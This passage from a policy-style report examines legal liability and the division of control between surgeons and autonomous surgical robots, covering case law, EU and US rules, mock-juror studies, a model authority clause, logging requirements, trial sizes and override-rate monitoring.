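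The doctrine let patients injured by a nurse or an intern recover damages from the surgeon. They might otherwise have recovered nothing, because charitable hospitals were then immune from many lawsuits. Pennsylvania abolished the immunity in 1965, and other states did so around the same time. In 1977 the Texas Supreme Court rejected the doctrine in *Sparger v. Worley Hospital*, a case about a sponge left inside a patient. It held that ordinary rules should decide whether a surgeon is liable for a nurse's negligence, which depends on whether the surgeon had the right to control the nurse's work. Some states still apply a version of the doctrine.

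The captain-of-the-ship doctrine is hard to apply to robots because it holds one person liable for another's negligence, and a robot cannot be negligent. But a guideline that names a "surgeon in command" could encourage lawyers to revive the doctrine. Its history is a reason for caution, since courts adopted it largely because hospitals could not be sued, and surgeons remained liable under it even after hospitals could be.

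### What the hospital must do

Hospitals can now be liable in two ways. They normally pay for the negligence of their employees, including nurses and, in many countries, surgeons. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by failing to maintain the robot or letting an unqualified surgeon use it. This second rule is called corporate negligence. Washington State's highest court adopted it in 1984, partly because hospitals are well placed to monitor their doctors and should have a financial reason to do so.

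Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues found no standard training module for surgical robots. Without one, checking qualifications is difficult, and an injured patient may blame the surgeon for misusing the machine while the surgeon blames the manufacturer for poor training. They also describe a robot that stalls harmlessly, after which the surgeon takes over and injures the patient. The robot caused the handover, but the surgeon's lack of practice, or the time lost, may have caused the injury. A hospital that let its surgeons stop practising the manual operation could share the blame.

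### *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*

A patient may bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer, arguing that the robot was badly made, that its design was unsafe, or that the manufacturer's warnings were inadequate. The Washington Supreme Court's *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017) is a useful case on warnings because the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer had all contributed to the decision to operate.

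In September 2008 a surgeon at Harrison Medical Center removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci robot. The surgeon had done 80 to 100 such operations by open surgery but only two with the robot, both under supervision. Those two were enough for Harrison's approval, while other hospitals in the state required three or four. Experts testified that a surgeon becomes confident with the robot after 150 to 250 procedures.

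Intuitive had advised surgeons to start with simple cases. For these, it recommended choosing patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery, and tilting them steeply head-down during the operation. Taylor's index was 39, and he had had three lower abdominal operations. Because of Taylor's weight, the surgeon did not use the steep tilt. The surgeon found a tear in Taylor's rectum and switched to open surgery. Taylor was left incontinent and unable to walk without help, and he died about four years later. A doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

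The surgeon and the hospital settled for undisclosed sums, according to the Associated Press (2017). Intuitive went to trial and won because the jury found that it had warned the surgeon adequately. The Supreme Court voted six to three to throw out the verdict and order a new trial.

Intuitive had relied on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. The court replied that a doctor does not stand between the manufacturer and the hospital in the same way. The hospital bought the robot, decided who could use it and needed the warnings to make that decision safely. The court compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft's manual as much as its pilots do.

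The majority also held that strict liability applied to the warnings, so Intuitive could be liable for inadequate warnings even if it had not been careless. Washington law exempts some useful but unavoidably dangerous products from strict liability, provided they come with adequate warnings. However, the court allowed the jury to consider whether the surgeon's negligence was a "superseding cause", meaning a later event that relieves the manufacturer of liability.

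For an autonomous robot, the same reasoning would require the manufacturer to tell the hospital when the robot is likely to misread anatomy, block a movement or stop. An update that changed those conditions would plausibly need a new warning. If a surgeon ignored a warning, the superseding-cause argument would help the manufacturer. The ruling binds only courts in Washington State, and the law firm Morrison Foerster called it an outlier that other states were unlikely to follow.

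### When FDA approval blocks a claim

US patients could lose some of these claims as robots become more autonomous. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route, shields a manufacturer from most state-law claims about a device's safety. The court had decided in 1996 that the 510(k) route generally gives no such protection. If greater autonomy moved a surgical robot from 510(k) to premarket approval, patients would find it harder to sue the manufacturer just as the robot began to make more decisions. They would then have more reason to sue the surgeon and the hospital.

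A patient may still sue under state law if the manufacturer broke the FDA's own requirements. If those requirements set a maximum stopping time and the robot took longer to stop, the patient could rely on that violation in court.

### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Robots already on the market by that date remain under the 1985 directive it replaces. Both directives require the patient to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

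The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a robot or separately. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. As long as a manufacturer controls the software, it can also be liable for a defect introduced by an update or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when it sold the product.

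The rules on proof may matter more in practice. A patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, such as the robot's logs. The court must presume that the robot was defective if the manufacturer refuses, if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

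In the gallbladder example, a robot that clips the wrong duct has not obviously malfunctioned, because its motors did what the software commanded. The patient would probably rely on the rule about complexity. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies to surgical robots, the lack of a working stop function could also support a presumption of defect.

Unlike the law in *Taylor*, the directive does not let the manufacturer pay the patient less when the surgeon's mistake contributed to an injury caused by a defect in the robot. The manufacturer may seek a contribution from the surgeon or the hospital afterwards. It also has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed that defence.

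None of this makes it easier to prove that a surgeon or hospital was careless. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and presume a causal link in some cases. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement and withdrew the proposal in 2025, so national law still governs claims based on fault.

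### Four outcomes of a disagreement

The table applies these rules to the disputed duct. It is a rough guide, since the answer depends on the country and on what the patient can prove.

| The surgeon | What happens | Who probably bears the loss now | What could change that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides and is right | The surgeon refuses a clip that would have closed the common bile duct | Nobody, because there is no injury | If the robot injured the duct before it stopped, the manufacturer for a defect or the hospital for poor maintenance |
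| Overrides and is wrong | The surgeon releases the robot's block and clips the common bile duct | The surgeon's insurer, or the hospital that employs the surgeon | The manufacturer may share the loss if the warning was unclear or false alarms had taught surgeons to ignore it |
| Defers and is right | The surgeon accepts a clip on the cystic duct | Nobody; the patient bears any complication that happens without fault or defect | Failure to warn the patient about that complication |
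| Defers and is wrong | The surgeon lets the robot clip the common bile duct | Disputed between surgeon, hospital and manufacturer; the patient, if none can be shown to be at fault and no defect is proved | Time to check points towards the surgeon; a clip that closed too fast to stop points towards the manufacturer |

Correct decisions rarely lead to lawsuits, so a surgeon gets no legal credit for the ducts saved by overriding the robot. A surgeon worried about liability will mainly compare two possible mistakes, overriding the robot when it is right and deferring to it when it is wrong, and choose the option whose mistake would be easier to defend. How jurors judge these mistakes could therefore affect what surgeons do.

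### How jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 US adults judged a doctor whose patient had been harmed by a chemotherapy dose. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or one five times higher, and the doctor had either followed the advice or given the other dose. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7, where a higher score meant a lower risk of liability.

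Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German adults and German physicians, because physicians serve as the court's experts in Germany. The table gives the average ratings after excluding some participants, mostly because they failed attention or comprehension checks.

| Participants | Accepts standard dose | Rejects standard dose | Accepts unusual dose | Rejects unusual dose |
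|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | about 6 | 5.79 |

Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who rejected advice to use the standard dose. That doctor had departed from both the AI's advice and normal practice, so the rating does not isolate the effect of disobeying the AI. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, rejecting it gave the doctor no clear advantage, even though the patient then received standard care. Legal scholars had expected doctors to be safer if they ignored unusual advice.

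The penalty for rejecting standard advice seems to have shrunk. Among US adults, the gap between accepting and rejecting it fell from 1.90 points in the earlier study to 0.71 in the later one. The studies recruited and screened people differently, so attitudes may have changed less than that.

The closest surgical equivalent to the lowest-rated doctor would be a surgeon who cuts an unclear duct after the robot has recommended a routine check. A shared-stop rule would put more surgeons in that position because it gives the robot a formal way to object.

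Two experiments about radiologists measured verdicts more directly. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 participants. In one scenario, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. When both had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

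The second experiment, with 282 mock jurors, used the same case but changed the radiologist's routine. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), nearly 75% thought a radiologist who looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, had failed in their duty. The figure fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

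A rough calculation shows how such verdicts could distort a surgeon's choice. Suppose a wrong override and a wrong deferral do equal harm, and the surgeon cares only about losing a lawsuit. If the radiology figures apply, the chance of losing is 75% after a wrong override and 50% after a wrong deferral. If *p* is the probability that the robot is right, overriding carries a risk of 0.75 × *p* and deferring a risk of 0.50 × (1 − *p*). Deferring is then safer for the surgeon when *p* is above 40%, but better for the patient only when *p* is above 50%. Between those values, the surgeon would defer to a robot that was probably wrong.

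With the 53% figure from the second experiment, the surgeon's threshold rises to about 49%, and the distortion nearly disappears. This is a legal reason, in addition to the clinical ones, to have surgeons mark the duct before they see the robot's label.

Participants in these experiments read short summaries and judged alone, without the rival experts or jury discussion of a real trial. A doctor made the final decision in every case, so the results provide little evidence about a robot that acts while the doctor watches.

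### Whether final authority should carry final responsibility

Many surgeons assume that the person in charge should answer for the result. Congdon (2026), in *AI in the OR*, quotes one who said that responsibility ultimately "falls on the shoulders" of the surgeon. There are good reasons for this view. It gives the patient one identifiable person to ask for an explanation, and it gives that person a strong motive to check the robot's work. If surgeons could override a robot without answering for the consequences, patients would have less protection against careless overrides.

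*The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery* (2024), a systematic review, finds that most writers on the ethics of robotic surgery agree that someone must always be responsible. The review identifies meaningful control over the device as the main consideration in deciding who that is. But a surgeon may have final authority under the guideline and still have very little control over a robot movement that lasts two seconds.

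In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they could only partly control. The blame placed on the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and the 2009 Air France crash, where operators made mistakes after automated systems had given them confusing information or handed them control without warning.

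A later case shows both sides of the dispute. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for poor supervision and for doing little about people's known tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver deserved some of the blame, but Uber had designed a job that people predictably do badly.

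Public opinion about surgery follows a similar pattern. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* reports a survey that used its own three levels of autonomy. When a robot malfunctioned while carrying out the surgeon's plan, the manufacturer was blamed in 63.4% of responses. When the robot made most or all of the decisions, the surgeon was blamed in 39.5%, the manufacturer in 25.1% and the hospital in 21.3%. The review *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* states that surgeons were blamed even when they had no part in the decision, and presents this as support for Elish's concern.

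In a smaller survey, reported in *Robotic surgery*, 61.8% of respondents blamed the manufacturer for a freak malfunction outside the doctor's control. People without medical training were more likely than medical professionals to blame the doctor. The surveys suggest that people blame the manufacturer when a machine visibly breaks, but are less sure whom to blame when it works normally and makes a bad choice, such as misreading a duct.

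The case for holding the surgeon responsible is convincing for decisions the surgeon makes, such as switching on an autonomous function, releasing a block or ignoring a clear warning. It is much weaker for a robot movement that nobody could have stopped. Making the surgeon liable for such a movement would not prevent the next injury, because the surgeon's only alternative would be to refuse to use the robot.

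### Proposed remedies

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose making liability follow control through "Robo-terms", modelled on the standard trade terms that fix when responsibility for goods passes from seller to buyer. The parties would agree in advance who answers for each stage of an operation. This suits a planned handover, such as when the robot mills the bone and the surgeon then fits the implant. It works less well for a dispute over a surgical clip, because control may change hands twice in a few seconds. The robot's log would have to record each change accurately, and someone other than the manufacturer should be able to read it.

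A simpler proposal would make the manufacturer pay for harm during autonomous steps. The manufacturer knows the robot's failure rate, can spread the cost over every sale, and is the only party that can correct the software. O'Sullivan and colleagues add that if a robot behaves unpredictably enough to injure someone, that unpredictability is evidence of a defect. British law on self-driving cars already moves much of the responsibility from the driver to the company behind the system.

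Manufacturers could respond to liability in ways that make surgery less safe. A robot might hand back control just before an injury so that the surgeon was formally in charge when it happened. The manufacturer should therefore remain liable after any handover the robot starts, for long enough that a surgeon could understand the situation. Manufacturers might also make robots block too many movements, because an unnecessary block would cost them almost nothing if they were liable for wrong clips while surgeons were liable for wrong overrides. A manufacturer should share the loss when frequent false alarms have led surgeons to release blocks without looking.

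No-fault funds compensate the patient without anyone having to prove who was to blame. New Zealand has covered accidental injuries this way since 1974, including many caused by medical treatment, and in return generally bars lawsuits for compensation. Sweden compensates many avoidable treatment injuries through patient insurance. The United States has a narrower fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose.

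A fund for autonomous surgery could charge robot makers a levy on each operation. Using invented figures of one injury per 2,000 operations and $500,000 per injury, the levy would have to be $250 before administrative costs. The fund would pay patients sooner, and surgeons would have less reason to obey a robot for legal protection. But under a flat levy, makers of safe and dangerous robots would pay the same amount. Adjusting the levy to each robot's record would restore the incentive to make robots safer, provided the fund still investigated causes. Patients would still have to show that the treatment had injured them, which can be difficult when they were already ill.

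Insurance needs less new law than any other remedy because surgeons, hospitals and manufacturers already buy it. But a patient may wait years while three insurers argue over whose client was at fault. Britain avoided this for self-driving cars by making the vehicle's insurer pay the victim first and letting it recover the money from others. A hospital's insurer could do the same for surgical robots.

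Insurers would need better data to set their prices. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues want a standard system for reporting robot failures that also covers near misses, because hospitals often report nothing when the patient is unharmed. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* cites critics who say existing databases capture AI-specific failures poorly. A standard system should also include cases where a surgeon correctly overrides the robot, since each may involve a robot error that would otherwise go unrecorded.

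In 2017 the European Parliament raised the more radical possibility of giving the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons" that could owe compensation. O'Sullivan and colleagues object that this could relieve the manufacturer of responsibility. The status would not produce any money for compensation either, because a robot could pay only from funds that a person or company had provided.

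The default rules proposed earlier would fit an arrangement in which the hospital's insurer pays first and then recovers the money from whoever had control. The surgeon would answer for releasing a block without the required check. The manufacturer would pay for any action the robot started by itself in a listed emergency, particularly if the surgeon could not cancel it. If a manufacturer were unwilling to accept that cost, the regulator would have a good reason to leave the emergency off the list.

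## Wording the clause and testing it

A hospital's insurer can recover money from whoever had control only if a rule settles who had it and a record shows this. The clause therefore has to specify details the default rules leave open, such as which command releases a block and who may switch off a force limit. No single body has the power to impose all these details, so the drafter has to divide the clause among several bodies before writing it.

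### Which body can impose each part

| Part of the clause | What it must settle | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | One named surgeon, and who takes over from that surgeon | Hospital |
| Default | Who prevails when no specific rule applies | Device regulator for how the robot responds; hospital for what the surgeon does |
| Exceptions | A closed list, each with a trigger, one action and a time limit | Device regulator |
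| Disabling a limit | Who may do it, with whose agreement and for how long | Device regulator for the control; hospital for the second person |
| Handover words | Fixed phrases, and who speaks them | Hospital, usually using a professional society's wording |
| Safe state | One for each task, and the time allowed to reach it | Device regulator |
| Data log | Which events, for how long, and who may read them | Device regulator for the recording; hospital for storage and access |
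| Training | Practice in stopping, releasing blocks and taking over | Device regulator for the manufacturer's course; hospital for who may operate |
| Patient information | Which steps the robot does and who can stop it | Hospital; a licensing board can discipline a surgeon who conceals it |

Licensing boards seldom write rules for one procedure and are better suited to setting general duties, such as training in an autonomous function before using it. Professional societies' standards can take effect when hospitals adopt them. In *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues suggest a similar division of work for measuring how well surgical AI performs. Manufacturers would develop the measures, the FDA would judge whether they are rigorous, and surgical societies would advise on whether they reflect what matters to patients.

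Training is the part most likely to cause a dispute. At an FDA meeting in 2015, Intuitive Surgical and surgeons disagreed about who should lead training on the company's robots, according to The Gray Sheet's *Regulate Robotic Surgery Devices By Function, Not Indication, Stakeholders Tell FDA* (2015). A clause that requires only "adequate training" would leave that question open. A clearer clause would require the manufacturer to teach what the controls do and the hospital to test whether the surgeon uses them at the right moment.

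### A model clause

The clause below shows one way to word the combination of defaults proposed earlier. The number in brackets is a placeholder until someone has tested it.

For the device regulator to impose on the manufacturer:

1. Anyone at the bedside or console can stop the device. It must reach the declared safe state for its task within [0.2] seconds of the command.
2. The device may halt itself or refuse a command. It must immediately announce what it has refused and why, and the surgeon in command must be able to take over the instruments by hand at once.
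3. Only a second, deliberate command from the surgeon in command releases a refusal or restarts the device. Before a clip, a cut or any other step in Annex 1, the surgeon must also enter the new evidence relied on, unless the surgeon has declared a bleed.
4. The device must not treat silence as approval. It must not repeat an action that the surgeon has stopped or rejected until the surgeon allows it.
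5. Annex 2 lists every exception to rules 1 to 4. Each entry states a measurable trigger, one permitted action, a time limit and whether the surgeon can cancel the action.
6. The device must record every event listed in Annex 3.

For the hospital to impose on the team:

7. Before the first incision, the team names the surgeon in command and the people who take over if that surgeon cannot act.
8. The surgeon in command may release a single refusal alone. Switching off a limit for longer requires the agreement of a second person named at the briefing, another safeguard in its place, and a check afterwards that the limit is back on.
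9. At a handover, unless an emergency leaves no time, the device announces what each instrument is holding, the bedside assistant confirms it by eye, and the surgeon says "I have control" before moving anything.
10. The surgeon in command decides any disagreement that these rules do not settle. If this rule conflicts with Annex 2, Annex 2 prevails.

Annex 2 would be empty at first.

Because the device cannot judge the evidence, a surgeon could get around Rule 3 by entering "X-ray" without taking one, or by falsely declaring a bleed to avoid the check. A stricter rule would require the X-ray image itself, but then the robot could block the surgeon whenever the X-ray machine was broken. Under Rule 3 as written, a reviewer can at least compare the entry with the video afterwards.

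The clause avoids the word "responsible". Under a UN regulation on driver-assistance systems, responsibility remains with the driver because such systems "do not completely take over the driving task". That reasoning would not cover a clip that a robot places by itself. A drafter who worries that courts will infer liability from the title "surgeon in command" could add that the title does not determine liability.

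### Gallbladder removal by phase

The next table applies the clause to a robot that does not yet exist as a product. The table leaves out who may stop the robot, because anyone may do so in every phase.

| Phase | Who starts each step | What the robot may refuse | What releases the refusal | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflating the abdomen and inserting instruments | The surgeon, by hand | Nothing | Not needed | Robot detached |
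| Lifting the gallbladder | The surgeon, once; the robot then holds it | Pulling harder than its force limit | A second command | Stop pulling and hold gently |
| Clearing tissue around the duct and artery | The surgeon, for one short stretch at a time | Entering a zone marked as dangerous | A second command | Current off, then back out along the same path |
| Clipping | The surgeon, clip by clip, after marking the structure on the screen | Closing on a structure it labels differently | New evidence and a second command | Open jaws stay open; closed jaws stay closed |
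| Cutting between the clips | The surgeon, cut by cut | Cutting where it cannot see a clip on each side | New evidence and a second command | Stop the blades and hold still |
| Separating the gallbladder from the liver | The surgeon, for one short stretch at a time | Using heat close to a clip or duct | A second command | Current off, then back out along the same path |
| Removing the gallbladder and closing | The surgeon, by hand | Nothing | Not needed | Robot detached |
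| Bleeding, in any phase | The surgeon | The same actions as in that phase | A second command alone | Keep any closed clamp closed |

The surgeon should tell the robot which phase the operation is in, as in Yee and colleagues' operations on rabbits, because a robot that mistook clipping for clearing would apply the wrong row.

The move from clearing to clipping needs the most care. By then the surgeon should have what is called the "critical view of safety", in which the tissue is clear, the lower gallbladder is off the liver, and only two structures enter the gallbladder. *Opportunities and obstacles in harnessing intraoperative data* (Hernandez and Marwaha, 2026) reports that researchers have already used recorded operations to check whether surgeons achieved this view. A robot could run the same check before offering to place a clip. However, a check that uses the robot's own camera should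 not count as new evidence under rule 3, because it is not independent.

### Wording for the rival rules

A regulator that prefers a different default would have to change only a few of the rules.

| Rule | Replacement or added wording | What else must change |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon primacy | "The device may warn the surgeon but must carry out every command it is physically able to carry out." | This replaces rules 2 and 3, and the refusal column of the phase table becomes a list of warnings |
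| Emergency takeover | "If [measured bleeding] lasts [time] and the surgeon has not acted, the device may press on the vessel for up to [time]. The surgeon may cancel this." | This becomes an entry in Annex 2, with the test results that support it |
| Earned authority | "For the steps in Annex 4, the device's choice prevails over the surgeon's. An entry lapses when the software, camera or patient group changes." | Rule 10 must give way to Annex 4, and someone must decide who restores a lapsed entry |

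The first row needs the words "physically able" because without them, a robot with a failing motor would have to either break the rule or move unsafely. Even with them, surgeon primacy requires a robot to keep moving based on a sensor reading it has identified as faulty. A drafter who objects to that already accepts part of shared stop.

### What the patient is told

In one fictional case from Jones and Bramstedt, the patient never learns that an AI-assisted robot will operate on her, because neither the consultation nor the consent form mentions it. Jones and Bramstedt want consent forms to disclose the use of AI, its risks and the relationship between surgeon and robot. They also want the device's label to state that a human must stay involved, which would give the surgeon a definite statement to pass on to the patient.

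For the gallbladder robot, the form could read: "The robot may place the clips and make the cuts by itself while your surgeon watches. Your surgeon can stop it, but a movement that has already started may take a moment to stop. You can ask your surgeon to do these steps by hand." If Annex 2 ever includes an action that nobody can cancel, the form should describe it.

A hospital can promise what the last sentence of that wording says only if its surgeons still do the steps by hand often enough to be good at them. The conversation should happen at a clinic visit, since a patient who first hears about the robot on the morning of surgery has little real chance to refuse.

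The same visit is the time to ask whether the patient would prefer a larger incision or having part of the gallbladder left behind if the surgeon still can't identify the ducts clearly, and to write down the answer.

*Enhancing Surgical Safety and Efficiency* (Siegel, Rotärmel and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies of operating-room recorders lost participants because patients or staff refused consent. Patients should be able to refuse sound and video recording of the room. But the robot's autonomous functions should be used only if its own log is kept, because otherwise the hospital could not count the robot's errors reliably.

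### What the robot records

The surgeon's written note is usually the main account of an operation, but *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* describes such notes as subjective, incomplete and prone to underreporting. Automated cars offer a better model. UNECE, the UN body that sets vehicle standards, covers their data storage in its *DSSAD guidance document*. The car records when the system switches on or off, leaves the conditions it was designed for, or falls back to a safer mode. Around a collision or similar event, it also stores continuous data on its movement and sensors.

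TRL, a British transport research company, explains that a log of each transfer of control helps establish who was operating the vehicle at the time of an incident and whether the system followed the right procedure. UNECE's working group agreed that the main purpose of recording was to monitor safety and identify when the system was in control, though others may use the data to settle liability. A surgical clause should state its purpose too. Staff may dislike constant recording, and *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* warns that it could discourage teams from taking high-risk cases.

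Annex 3 could list these events, all timed by one clock:

- each label, with the robot's stated confidence, and each proposal, approval and rejection;
- each stop, refusal and release, with the evidence the surgeon entered;
- each change of control, and each limit switched off or on;
- the software version, and the camera images for 30 seconds before and after any of these events except routine labels.

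*Training in robotic surgery, replicating the airline industry* describes dVLogger, a recorder that researchers built to take data directly from the da Vinci robot. The best-studied recorder for the whole operating room is the OR Black Box, which combines video, sound and the patient's vital signs. All 17 studies that Siegel and colleagues reviewed used this product, and its founder co-authored 13 of them, so independent evidence is scarce.

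Operating-room recordings made for learning may be poor evidence in a dispute. *Implementing structured team debriefing using a Black Box in the operating room* describes how an Amsterdam hospital recorded from the pause before surgery to the final sign-out, removed personal identifiers and sent the encrypted data to a contractor in Canada. A recording that starts at the pause would miss an earlier mistake in setting up the robot. Removing identifiers protects privacy, but an injured patient needs someone to be able to find the right recording.

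Hernandez and Marwaha report that robotic surgery has no universally adopted vocabulary for its data, although SAGES and Intuitive are among the groups working on one. Until one is adopted, one manufacturer may call an event a "pause" and another may call it a "stop", so nobody can compare their robots' override rates. Hernandez and Marwaha point to radiology, where a common format lets hospitals exchange images between different makers' machines.

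General standards for AI logs are further along. ISO/IEC 24970 sets requirements for logging events in AI systems, according to the German standards body DIN's entry for it, *Artificial intelligence*. This standard and a European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, are relevant to Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Neither standard was final in June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). Both apply to AI of every kind, so anyone drafting a clause for surgery would still need something like Annex 3. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but a damaged bile duct can narrow and cause symptoms later than that, so the clause should require several years.

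### Trials in which someone is wrong

In a disagreement trial, a surgical team and the robot perform a simulated operation in which the researchers know the true anatomy. The researchers can use a simulator, a physical model or animal organs on a bench.

| Case | How to create it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is wrong | Make the robot label the common bile duct as the cystic duct | The surgeon refuses the clip or stops it in time |
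| The surgeon is wrong | Use anatomy that misled most surgeons in a pilot study | The robot refuses, and the surgeon checks and changes course |
| Both are wrong | Use the same anatomy and make the robot share the mistake | A routine check or a colleague catches it |
| Both are right | Use ordinary anatomy | The operation proceeds without needless stops |

In the first three cases, the trial fails if the surgeon or robot clips or cuts the wrong structure, whoever made the final decision. The third case involves no disagreement but is worth including because it shows whether the hospital needs a dye X-ray in every operation. Each case also needs a version with bleeding to test the exception in rule 3.

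The researchers should record more than the final result:

- the time from the start of a wrong movement to the surgeon's command, the time from the command to stillness, and the distance travelled in between;
- whether the surgeon made a real check before releasing a refusal;
- the number and length of needless stops, and the blood lost in the bleeding versions;
- whether each member of the team, asked at an unexpected moment, can name who has control.

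*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes two ways a takeover can begin. The supervisor may decide to step in, which requires watching constantly and predicting well what the robot will do next, or the robot may ask for help when it is uncertain. Trials should cover both. Most earlier research on robots that ask for help used simulated supervisors, but these trials need real surgeons because they have to measure how long a surgeon takes to notice the need to take over.

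Experience affects when people step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), an experiment outside surgery, novices intervened early, while more experienced operators waited until the robot met an obstacle. Experts then guided it away from the trouble, but non-experts often sent it on detours. An expert surgeon who waited might recover well from a poor dissection but be too late to stop the robot from placing a clip. Trials need to include both trainees and experts and report their results separately.

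Researchers also have to decide how often the robot should be wrong. If it errs in every third operation, participants will soon watch it more closely than they would at work. One error in 20 operations is more realistic, but collecting 299 errors at that rate would take 5,980 simulated operations. A sensible compromise is to test the controls with frequent errors and test attention in a smaller trial with rare errors.

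### How many trials are enough

If a system fails with probability *f* each time, its chance of succeeding *n* times in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

That gives 31% for SRT-H's eight successes in eight attempts. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025), a review of robotic assistants tested in simulation, on models or on tissue outside the body, lists one assistant with a 100% completion rate. A 100% rate means little without the number of attempts, since even ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a failure rate of 26%.

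To show a failure rate below 1%, 0.99ⁿ must fall below 0.05, which takes 299 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total rises to 473, and with two it rises to 628. (These are one-sided limits. The two-sided convention gives 37% for eight successes and 368 trials for the 1% target, so the clause should state which it uses.)

A system that meets the limit can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. At 0.1% the chance is 74%. Manufacturers would do better to plan a larger test that allows a few failures. Regulators should make them register every test in advance, because a system that fails exactly 1% of the time passes about one test in 20, and a manufacturer that ran ten tests without reporting the failed ones would have a 40% chance of at least one pass.

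The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and 30 trials with the same surgeon are not. Suppose ten surgeons do 30 trials each, and results from the same surgeon have a correlation of 0.1, an invented figure. By a standard approximation, the 300 trials provide as much information as about 77 independent ones, and having no failures shows a failure rate below 3.8%. If 100 surgeons do three trials each, the 300 trials are equivalent to 250 independent ones, and the limit is 1.2%. Recruiting more surgeons is expensive, but it adds much more information than giving the same surgeons more cases.

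### What the trials cannot show

The rate of patient injury depends on how often the robot is wrong in practice as well as on the failure rate in a disagreement trial. If the robot chooses the wrong duct in 1% of operations and the team misses 1% of those errors, one patient in 10,000 is injured. If the team misses 30%, the rate is 3 in 1,000, which is roughly how often surgeons now injure a main bile duct in keyhole gallbladder removal. The robot's error rate has to be measured in real patients, for example through the shadow deployment in the FDA's proposed competency assessment.

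Showing that the injury rate is below 3 in 1,000 would take 998 operations in a row without an injury. Simulations cannot replace real operations, because participants know that nobody will be hurt and have not spent two years watching the robot get it right. Guzman and colleagues want the strictest regulation, including randomised trials, for any technology that can start an irreversible action by itself. They also want those trials to study how hospitals use the device, since the same AI may work well in one hospital and badly in another.

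### Monitoring the robot in use

The override rate is simple to count but easily misread. The table gives invented figures for four hospitals. At each, the robot proposes 1,000 clips, and 20 of those proposals are wrong.

| Hospital | Overrides | Overrides that were right | Needless overrides | Robot errors the surgeon accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 25 | 5 | 20 | 15 |
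| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| D | 200 | 19 | 181 | 1 |

Hospitals A and B have the same override rate, but B accepts 15 times as many errors. Every override at C is right, yet C is the most dangerous of the four hospitals. The last column matters most to patients, and counting overrides cannot reveal it, so someone has to review a random sample of operations in which the surgeon accepted everything. At C, a sample of 100 would contain about two errors. The reviewers should judge the anatomy before they learn how the robot or the surgeon identified it.

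A very low override rate may mean that the robot is good, that surgeons have stopped checking, that the override is awkward to use, or that surgeons switch the function off beforehand in difficult cases. A very high rate may come from a poor robot, an update that changed its behaviour, harder cases, or new surgeons who step in early. At Hospital D the high rate comes from distrust, which protects the patients but wastes time and may remove the reason for having the robot.

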